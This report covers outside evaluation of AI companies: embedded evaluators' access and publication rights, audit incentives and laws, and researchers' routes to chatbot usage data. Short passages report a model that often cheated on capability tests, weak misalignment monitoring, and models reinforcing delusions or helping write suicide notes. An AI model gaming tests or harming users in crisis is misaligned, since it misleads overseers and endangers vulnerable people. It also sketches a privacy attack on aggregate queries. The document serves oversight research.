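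The comparison with banking also has a serious flaw, because a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law and the bank can't end the supervision. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, though it had made a public promise and would have to explain its decision publicly.

Evaluators asked mainly for more access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because a model can cause trouble inside the company long before then. Apollo wanted access equivalent to an employee's. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*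 (2026).

### Anthropic pays an evaluator

On September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the company's first embedded evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

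Anthropic chose the evaluator and funds the work directly. Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer, and Stanciuc notes that no other organization uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on a larger scale.

A customer has some reason to be strict, because it suffers if the product fails. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a frightening report about Claude could put off its clients. The fee is probably a smaller worry for the parent company. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, less than 1% of the firm's 2025 revenue of about $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller, and its managers could come to depend on the contract.

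A month later, Anthropic listed independence as one requirement for evaluators, writing that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty's arrangement is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that rule, and Anthropic's best defense is that no better source of funding exists yet.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published in June 2026 shows how much control a company could have before the September promises. METR tested the model under a standard confidentiality agreement and disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the text.

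METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review would check only for confidential information. METR hadn't changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

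That right covered some of the post's most important claims. METR's own measurements of the model's abilities were very uncertain, because the model often cheated on the tests. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. It was also somewhat reassured by OpenAI's willingness to tell it about incidents inside the company. Even readers who believe METR was sincere can wonder whether OpenAI would have approved a post that used the same kind of evidence to reach an alarming conclusion.

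Reuters reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, despite their promises. Its sources were two anonymous people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and forbidding anyone to work inside two companies at once.

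The fear is reasonable, since a few details about how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a rival. But the proposed remedies would make audits worse. Employees are less likely to admit a problem while a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who can work at only one company can't compare it with others. Another source told Reuters that evaluators may need information a company considers a trade secret in order to judge risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

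*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said the report didn't fit all its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

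The right to sign off a report, which Anthropic's answer concedes, is a form of editorial control, and it applies to the firms with the least experience of resisting a company's objections. Faculty, which was appointed less than a month earlier, seems to be one of them. Both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's negotiations with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to Reuters' sources.

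*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the much better terms Anthropic announced for METR on October 15. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

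### METR's October review of Anthropic

Five days after that announcement, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment (their pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

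METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they convinced METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report would therefore have overrated the monitoring.

This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator with inside access can be both useful and critical. METR told the public that the examples it couldn't show them were unfavorable. Anthropic doesn't seem to have punished METR for this. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, which alarmed some people in the field.

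But one review can't show that METR would be as frank about a finding that threatened Anthropic's survival. METR also agreed with the company's main conclusion, so its review was far from the worst news an evaluator could deliver.

### OpenAI's November program

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of AI models. It includes rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

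According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December and take no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs, must approve each person, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

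Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo regards its right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential.

The terms compare with METR's at Anthropic as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
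| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can cut | Material in narrow categories agreed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
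| What the assessor can say about cuts | Whether they were justified | Whether they affected its conclusions | How they affected its conclusions |

"Other non-public information" is a broad category, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model was deceiving its users at the company, the public might never hear of it. However, the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

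Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo described the rule in a thread quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it could also discourage employees from speaking up, since Apollo might have to ask OpenAI to confirm what they said.

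METR has more freedom than Goodfire, but OpenAI set the scope of METR's work. METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training, and can set its own priorities for that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he also cites a report that Goodfire rejected OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

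Few people outside OpenAI thought the program matched what Altman had pledged. Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

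Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the fall, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract. He has reason to resent OpenAI, but he was also its technical contact for two outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

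Mowshowitz fairly concludes that people should be glad OpenAI voluntarily let in four credible organizations, but should also acknowledge that it didn't keep Altman's promise.

### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly about how little it could see. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

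Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo that the access fell short even of what OpenAI had announced in November and was too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

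Both sides may be describing the same offer accurately. OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models, training data and evaluation results, and one part of one model's training fits that wording. Chen's word "initial" also allows for more access later. The two organizations could settle much of the argument by publishing the agreed scope and a list of what Apollo has asked for and received. If they never agreed on a scope in writing, Apollo began the work with very little protection.

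Apollo wants more access, so it has a reason to make the current offer sound too limited. Even so, its complaint is a good sign for the right to explain limits in public. Apollo made the problem public within weeks, instead of staying silent and including a vague paragraph about constraints in a spring report. OpenAI's response will be more informative. Other assessors will learn that complaining works if OpenAI widens the scope, or that they should keep quiet if it drops Apollo from the next round.

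### What an audit of harm to users would need

These assessments mostly cover how models behave and whether the company's safeguards would catch them misbehaving. Even if they all went perfectly, they might not reveal how many people ChatGPT or Claude has harmed. For example, Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation during its pilot, although it has separately studied mental health.

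An audit of harm to users would have to start from different records: complaints, conversations flagged by safety software, and case files showing what staff decided and why. In the cases of Allan Brooks and Jesse Van Rootselaar, for instance, such files might show why OpenAI's staff didn't pass the warnings on.

The auditors would also have to draw the sample themselves. Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints of harm and badly mishandles 200 of them, or 2%. A random sample of 300 would contain about six mishandled complaints, and the chance that it would contain none is about 0.2% (0.98³⁰⁰). If the company chose the 300 from cases its staff had marked as resolved, the auditors might see no mishandled complaints.

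If none of the 300 randomly sampled complaints had been mishandled, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all complaints had been (1 − 0.05^(1/300)). To learn about people who were harmed but never complained, they would also need to read some conversations that nobody had complained about and the software hadn't flagged.

The terms that companies now offer embedded assessors would make it difficult to audit complaints. Anthropic can redact customer data, and complaints consist almost entirely of it. Auditors could still report that a company mishandled 12 of 300 complaints without revealing anything about the people who made them. Apollo's rule about employees could be a bigger obstacle. If a support employee told an auditor that in June her team had stopped reading complaints about self-harm, the auditor could publish this only with the company's confirmation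 or proof from elsewhere.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

Auditors may plausibly go easy on companies that hire them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized trial of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

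The study covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once:

- The regulator's program assigned auditors to factories at random.
- The auditors' fees came from a central pool and didn't depend on what they reported.
- Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements, without telling the auditors in advance which ones.
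- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at factories that had kept the old system, to check how honest its auditors were. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories broke the legal limit for particulates, tiny pieces of soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put them to pass a factory without attracting attention.

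Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from the regulator, which could close them down, so accurate reports probably reduced pollution partly because a bad one could lead to penalties.

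Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest people, had corrupted the audits. A company may therefore not solve the problem by hiring a firm with a good reputation.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated factories got all the changes at once. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less. AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits, because a second instrument can measure the dust from a chimney, but two competent people may disagree about whether a chatbot harmed someone. Some facts would be easy to recheck, though, such as whether a company answered a complaint about self-harm or how long it took to act on a flag.

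Random assignment would be harder for AI, because few organizations can evaluate advanced models and companies worry about letting in people who might later work for a rival. An industry fund would be simpler. Companies could pay into it in proportion to their number of users, and a board with no ties to them could choose the auditors. Anthropic says it would prefer something like this to paying Accenture.

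### Laws that require audits

A law can stop a company from skipping an audit, but only if officials can tell which companies need one. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias no more than a year before the employer uses it, and the employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

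The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The employer has to publish the ratio, but this law sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio can comply and still risk a lawsuit under another law.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit results, as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

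The other 373 may not have broken the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be ignoring it. Outsiders, including rejected candidates, can't tell which. Employers with bad results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the posted audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

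Weak enforcement made this worse. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller checked the city's work. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will go further by requiring large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no other state law required this when the governor signed the bill in July 2026. The law should avoid New York City's main problem, because the companies that build the most advanced models are very few and well known.

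An annual duty also stops a company from choosing whether and when to invite auditors in. But it doesn't by itself solve Gujarat's problem, since factories there also faced a yearly legal requirement. If Illinois companies choose and pay their own auditors and nobody rechecks the work, the state could easily get reports that look accurate but have little value.

The audits may also have little to do with everyday harm. SB 315 resembles California's SB 53, which makes companies publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor could properly check whether a company followed such a framework without reading any user complaints.

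### How to tell whether audits work

The most direct way to test company-paid audits is to repeat some of them. A regulator could choose one audit in ten at random and have a second team examine the same records without seeing the original conclusions. In Gujarat, this kind of check revealed the gap between 7% and 59%. If second teams regularly found serious problems that the company-paid auditors had missed, that would mean the auditors were too weak, too friendly or too restricted in what they could see.

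Two teams can also help to estimate what both have missed. Say that one finds 20 serious problems, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's problems, which suggests that it finds about half of all problems, so the total would be about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 different problems, which leaves an estimated five undiscovered. The real number of undiscovered problems is probably higher, because the problems one team overlooks are often hard for anyone to find.

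Audit results suspiciously close to a limit would be a warning sign. If a company promised to answer at least 95% of complaints about self-harm within a day, and its auditors reported 95.2%, 95.1% and 95.3% in successive years, someone should recount the complaints.

Lawsuits and hospital records offer another check, but they require care. If lawsuits revealed 30 serious complaints that a company had received before an audit, auditors who had read a random 5% of all complaints would probably have seen only one or two of them. It would be unfair to blame the auditors for missing the rest, unless they had reported that the company's system for handling complaints worked well.

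Researchers could also track what happens to auditors who write unfavorable reports. If companies renewed 90% of contracts after a favorable report and 50% after an unfavorable one, other auditors would notice. The comparison would need to account for the quality of the audits, because a company may have a good reason to replace an auditor who made mistakes.

An audit regime could pass all these tests and still fail to help users. To find out whether it helps, regulators could start auditing complaint handling at randomly chosen companies a year before the rest, and compare how many serious complaints went unanswered in each group. There may be too few large AI developers for such a trial, but thousands of smaller companies build chatbots on their models, and many of these companies also receive complaints from people in distress.

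## How outside researchers can get data on real use

Auditors mostly check how well a company deals with problems. To learn how often a chatbot harms people, or what happens to them afterward, outside researchers need data on how people use it. Users can donate their chats, the company can share information or run researchers' queries on its data, and a regulator or judge can order the company to hand over records.

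| Route | What the researcher sees | Who can refuse | Protection for users | Harms the route can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Volunteers' full chat histories | Each user | Consent and removal of identifiers | Common harms, and changes in one person over months |
| Company partnership | Whatever the company agrees to share | The company | Patterns instead of chats | Bad replies to particular kinds of user |
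| Query run within the company | Totals and percentages | The company | No results for small groups | Patterns visible in chats, including rare ones |
| Legal right | Data that a regulator approves | The regulator; the company can object | Vetting and secure rooms | Risks to society from the largest services |
| Court order | Records relevant to a lawsuit | A judge | Limits on who may read the records and why | The harm at issue in the case |

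### Data donation

In data donation, users download their own chat histories and give them to researchers. A company can't easily prevent this, because the main chatbots let people export their chats and European privacy law entitles people to a copy of their personal data.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) recruited donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site where people do small online tasks for money. Donors consented, uploaded ChatGPT's official export file and reported their age bracket, gender and country. They earned more than the local minimum hourly wage. The files went back to the day each donor opened the account and contained 1.24 million user messages. Zaman and Garimella dropped people with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057 users to analyze.

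Researchers usually remove names and other identifiers before they read anything. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected a year of ChatGPT chats from 36 American undergraduates, who uploaded them to a secure server for anonymization. The team also chose not to ask about the students' backgrounds or what they were studying. This protected the students, but nobody can tell which kinds of student the findings describe.

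Donated chat histories can cover products from competing companies. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gathered 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which no single company could have done from its own logs. The researchers can't release the conversations, so they published their code with mock data, which lets others check how the analysis works but not repeat it on the real chats.

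The main weakness of donated chat histories is sampling. People who do online tasks for money may use chatbots differently from everyone else, and a donor can delete embarrassing chats before exporting the rest. Researchers could instead start with a random sample of adults. Tech Policy Press cites a survey in which 52% of Americans said they used chatbots weekly, so 10,000 randomly chosen adults would include about 5,200 weekly users. If a fifth of those agreed to donate, the researchers would have about 1,040 histories. They could then use survey answers to check whether the 4,160 who refused were lonelier or sicker than the donors, or used chatbots more.

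Paid panels can produce larger samples. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analyzed chats from 2,626 Americans who had shared their ChatGPT or Gemini histories through the data company Measure Protocol. To find signs that users were having trouble following an answer, they looked for users who repeated a request or asked what the answer meant. The data included roughly 41,500 conversations about health.

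A random sample of that size would be large enough to measure a common harm. If 5% of users had the problem, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points. But researchers would need about 143,000 donors to find 100 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, based on OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%.

### What Transluce learned with help from AI companies

A company can help outside researchers without showing them any chats. In August 2026, Transluce, the non-profit lab that later became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, published an evaluation of how AI models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like real ones.

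Transluce created 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult borderline cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, with 77 variants of models from eight developers. The models dated from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the effects of the rest are less clear.

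The newer models did much better than the older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining failures occurred when users asked for help with a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested it was about the user's own death, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes. Axios reports that replies increasingly contained both helpful and harmful material, such as advice to seek support followed by the text the user had asked for. A company that measured only how often its chatbot recommended a crisis line would count such a reply as a success.

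OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so it could compare their consumer apps with the APIs that most evaluators test. Apps may have safeguards that the APIs lack, and Anthropic tells evaluators not to use its API to measure risk in a consumer chatbot.

Transluce found that models weren't generally safer in the apps than through the API, apart from the apps' banners that direct people to crisis resources. This makes API tests of how models handle mental health more credible than many people would have guessed, but the finding may not hold for other behavior. Amani and colleagues found that Grok and DeepSeek sent several web searches at once in their apps but only one at a time through the API.

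Transluce couldn't make the comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, because their developers no longer offered them in the apps. The 69% to 82% figure therefore comes from the API alone, and people who used those models in an app may have had a better or worse experience.

Simulation lets researchers test every model with the same difficult user without endangering anyone. But the failure rate depends on which users they simulate. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of borderline cases and 2% of ordinary ones. It will fail 21% of the time in a simulation where half the cases are borderline, but only 2.4% of the time in real use if one case in 100 is. Transluce's percentages are therefore good for comparing models but poor for estimating how many people get a harmful reply.

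A simulated user also can't fall ill, recover or die, so the evaluation can't show what a bad reply does to anyone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that even the newer tests of long conversations are simulated, and instead studies people with recent mental health concerns. Real people also do things a designer wouldn't think of. While Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, was working on the evaluation, a friend showed her fiction Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide. It included Claude's predictions of how Schwettmann might react.

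Transluce released its transcripts, more than a million of the judges' results, a dataset of the usage patterns and a template of its legal agreements with the companies. Outsiders can therefore rescore the conversations, but they can't check whether the patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic accurately represent the underlying chats. A company that dislikes the results can also decline to help next time.

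### Queries run within a company

A company can also analyze real conversations to answer an outside researcher's question and return only totals. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. METR studied a similar number from the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic ran and paid for the software, and its staff reviewed every group of results before sharing them.

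The pilot left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API. If another company built a companion app on Claude and its users became dangerously attached to it, these studies would miss them.

In a study of ChatGPT use, researchers compared users' jobs and education through a "clean room", which limited their access to that data. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard explains that an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. They received results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

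Suppose a university team wants to know how often a chatbot fails to suggest outside help to users who talk about harming themselves. A well-run query would go through these steps:

1. The team defines a self-harm conversation and a failure. It has to decide, for example, whether to include song lyrics, a worried parent or a user who mentions an attempt ten years ago.
2. Clinicians label a few thousand public or donated conversations, and the team measures how many cases its software misses and how many it flags wrongly.
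3. The company's privacy staff check that the code can't return names or quotations. An engineer whom the company doesn't employ checks that it will run the approved code on the agreed sample.
4. The company runs the code, and the software turns its labels into totals.
5. The company removes or merges results for small groups and sends the rest to the team.

How researchers define a type of use can greatly change how common it appears. The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. About 1,300 of them (0.21%) were about mental health if an identifiable real person had to be seeking help for a psychological problem. If any mental health content counted, the total was about 30,400 (4.90%).

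Withholding the figure for a small group doesn't hide it if readers can calculate it from the other figures. For example, a company might find that 1,832 users had self-harm conversations: 620 aged 18 to 24, 910 aged 25 to 44, 240 aged 45 to 64, and 62 aged 65 or over. If it reported only groups of at least 100, it would withhold the last figure, but anyone could recover it by subtracting the other three from the total. The company would have to merge the two oldest groups and report 302 users aged 45 or over.

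Someone could also learn about an individual by comparing two queries. If one query found 143 users who had talked about self-harm, and the same query without a small village found 142, the difference would reveal that one person in that village had talked about self-harm. To prevent this, the company can limit overlapping queries or add a small random number to each result. An error of about five would barely affect a total of 1,832 but would hide any single person.

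These protections can also hide the harm. If 0.15% of 250,000 conversations involved self-harm and the chatbot failed in a tenth of those 375, there would be about 38 failures, too few to report even if each involved a different user. The team would need about 670,000 conversations to reach 100 failures, and about four times as many to compare four equal age groups.

Companies could also track changes over time by running the same query repeatedly on their users' conversations. Georgetown Law (2025) notes OpenAI's warning that its future estimates of users in distress might not be comparable with past ones. If outsiders kept the approved code and a company ran it on a new random sample every quarter, the numbers couldn't appear to improve just because the company had changed how it defined distress.

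### A legal right to data

All of these queries depend on the company agreeing to run them. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers ask a regulator to require access instead. For data that isn't public, the process works as follows:

1. The European Commission designates a platform or search engine as very large, which requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.
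2. A researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that she can keep the data safe. She must also ask only for what she needs and publish her results free of charge.
3. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base checks the application. The research must concern a systemic risk in the EU, which can include serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, or the company's measures against such a risk.
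4. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator decides, and the company provides the data under the agreed safeguards. A company that breaks the act can face a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

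The act was written for social media, online shops and search engines, but it also covers AI features within designated services, such as the AI-written summaries in Google Search. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the act into how X deployed Grok.

Data on standalone chatbots is harder to get. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But researchers have no right to the data until the Commission designates the service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to do so. If it designated only the search feature, OpenAI could argue that researchers had no right to data on a conversation about suicide that involved no search.

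Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under Article 40 only since October 29, 2025. The article also covers public data, and companies' record on providing it isn't encouraging. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Companies will probably resist much harder when researchers ask for private conversations instead of posts that anyone can see.

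### The fight over ChatGPT logs

A court can order a company to hand over private conversations, as one did in the copyright dispute between The New York Times and OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

The Times and other news organizations also wanted to search old chats for copies of their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. It proposed to search the sample itself and provide only the relevant chats. In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and a second judge upheld the order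 in January 2026.

OpenAI's proposal would have let it decide which evidence the news organizations could see in the lawsuit. Without the full sample, they also couldn't have calculated how often ChatGPT copied their work. But none of the users whose chats were in the sample had agreed to share them, and they had no practical way to refuse.

The court order does little for research on other harms. If one conversation in 2,000 concerned suicide, the sample of 20 million would include 10,000 such conversations, but the lawyers and experts who can read them may use them only for the lawsuit. A court order is more useful when the lawsuit is about the harm itself. For example, the families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting have put some of the attacker's conversations on the public record.

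### What anonymized chats still reveal

Removing names from chats doesn't make them anonymous. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of their donors' messages, and half the donors had revealed some within the first 14% of their history. The researchers removed messages in which people described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked a language model to guess who had written the rest.

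The researchers scored the guesses using F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender, so sharing shorter histories would give little protection.

The country result may overstate the danger. The paper's introduction describes removing place names and other named entities, but its methods section describes using the name-finding software only to count disclosures. If place names stayed in, the country of a user who asked for restaurants in Lagos would have been easy to guess.

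The model also relied on stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A researcher who used it to compare harm among men and women would put half of the women in the wrong group.

Guessing someone's country is a long way from finding out who they are, but small details add up. In a town of 50,000, about 25,000 people are women. If 15% of those are between 25 and 34, 2% of that group are nurses, and 1% of those nurses have just had twins, the expected number of people who fit is less than one:

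50,000 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.75

A neighbor who read her chats would probably recognize her, even though no single message identified her.

Secure rooms reduce this risk because researchers can't take copies of the chats away. They can still remember what they read, so vetting matters too. A regulator can exclude people with an obvious conflict of interest, forbid attempts to identify users and ban anyone who breaks the rules. A researcher may still come across her neighbor's chats, but these measures give her a strong reason to stop reading and report it.

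Researchers who receive only totals see no chats they could recognize. Anthropic describes rules intended to ensure that each published finding represents a meaningful diversity of users. In its pilot, a third-party privacy audit did not identify anyone. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that the audit missed an important attack, in which an outside researcher, or someone she knows, plants fake conversations in Claude to extract information about a real user.

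A minimum group size may not be enough to protect users' privacy. If a company reports only on groups of at least 100 users, an attacker could, in a simple attack, open 99 accounts and have conversations very similar to the one she suspects her target had. If the group then appears in the results, she has reason to think the target is in it, and the summary may include details she didn't plant. *CLIOPATRA* acknowledges that a real attack could require millions of fake conversations, which would be difficult for an academic but perhaps not for a criminal group or a government.

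The privacy risk therefore depends on how researchers get the data. Giving them copies of redacted chats from people who never consented is hard to justify. Letting a vetted team read a few hundred chats in a secure room is much safer, and reporting totals with strong privacy protections is safer still.

### Which route suits which harm

For a rare, severe harm such as psychosis, researchers should start with a query run within the company, because only the company has enough users to find many cases. The query's totals won't show who became ill, so the company would also need to invite some users to donate their histories and talk to a clinician. If the company refuses to run the query, Article 40 is the best alternative where it applies.

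Data donation works well for studying common, mild harms, such as lost sleep or confusing health advice. A few thousand participants are enough to measure these harms, and researchers can ask them how they slept, which chat logs don't reliably record. Researchers also don't need the company's help. A query of the company's chat logs would cover more people but would miss everyone who never mentioned the problem to the chatbot.

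Harm to people who never used the system is the hardest to study by any of these routes. A woman whose ex-partner uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of her has no chats to donate, and a query can count suspicious requests but does not reveal what happened to her. A court order is the most useful of the five routes because a victim can demand records from a company she has no account with. But she has to know which company's system was involved, and lawsuits are too slow and expensive to show how common the harm is.

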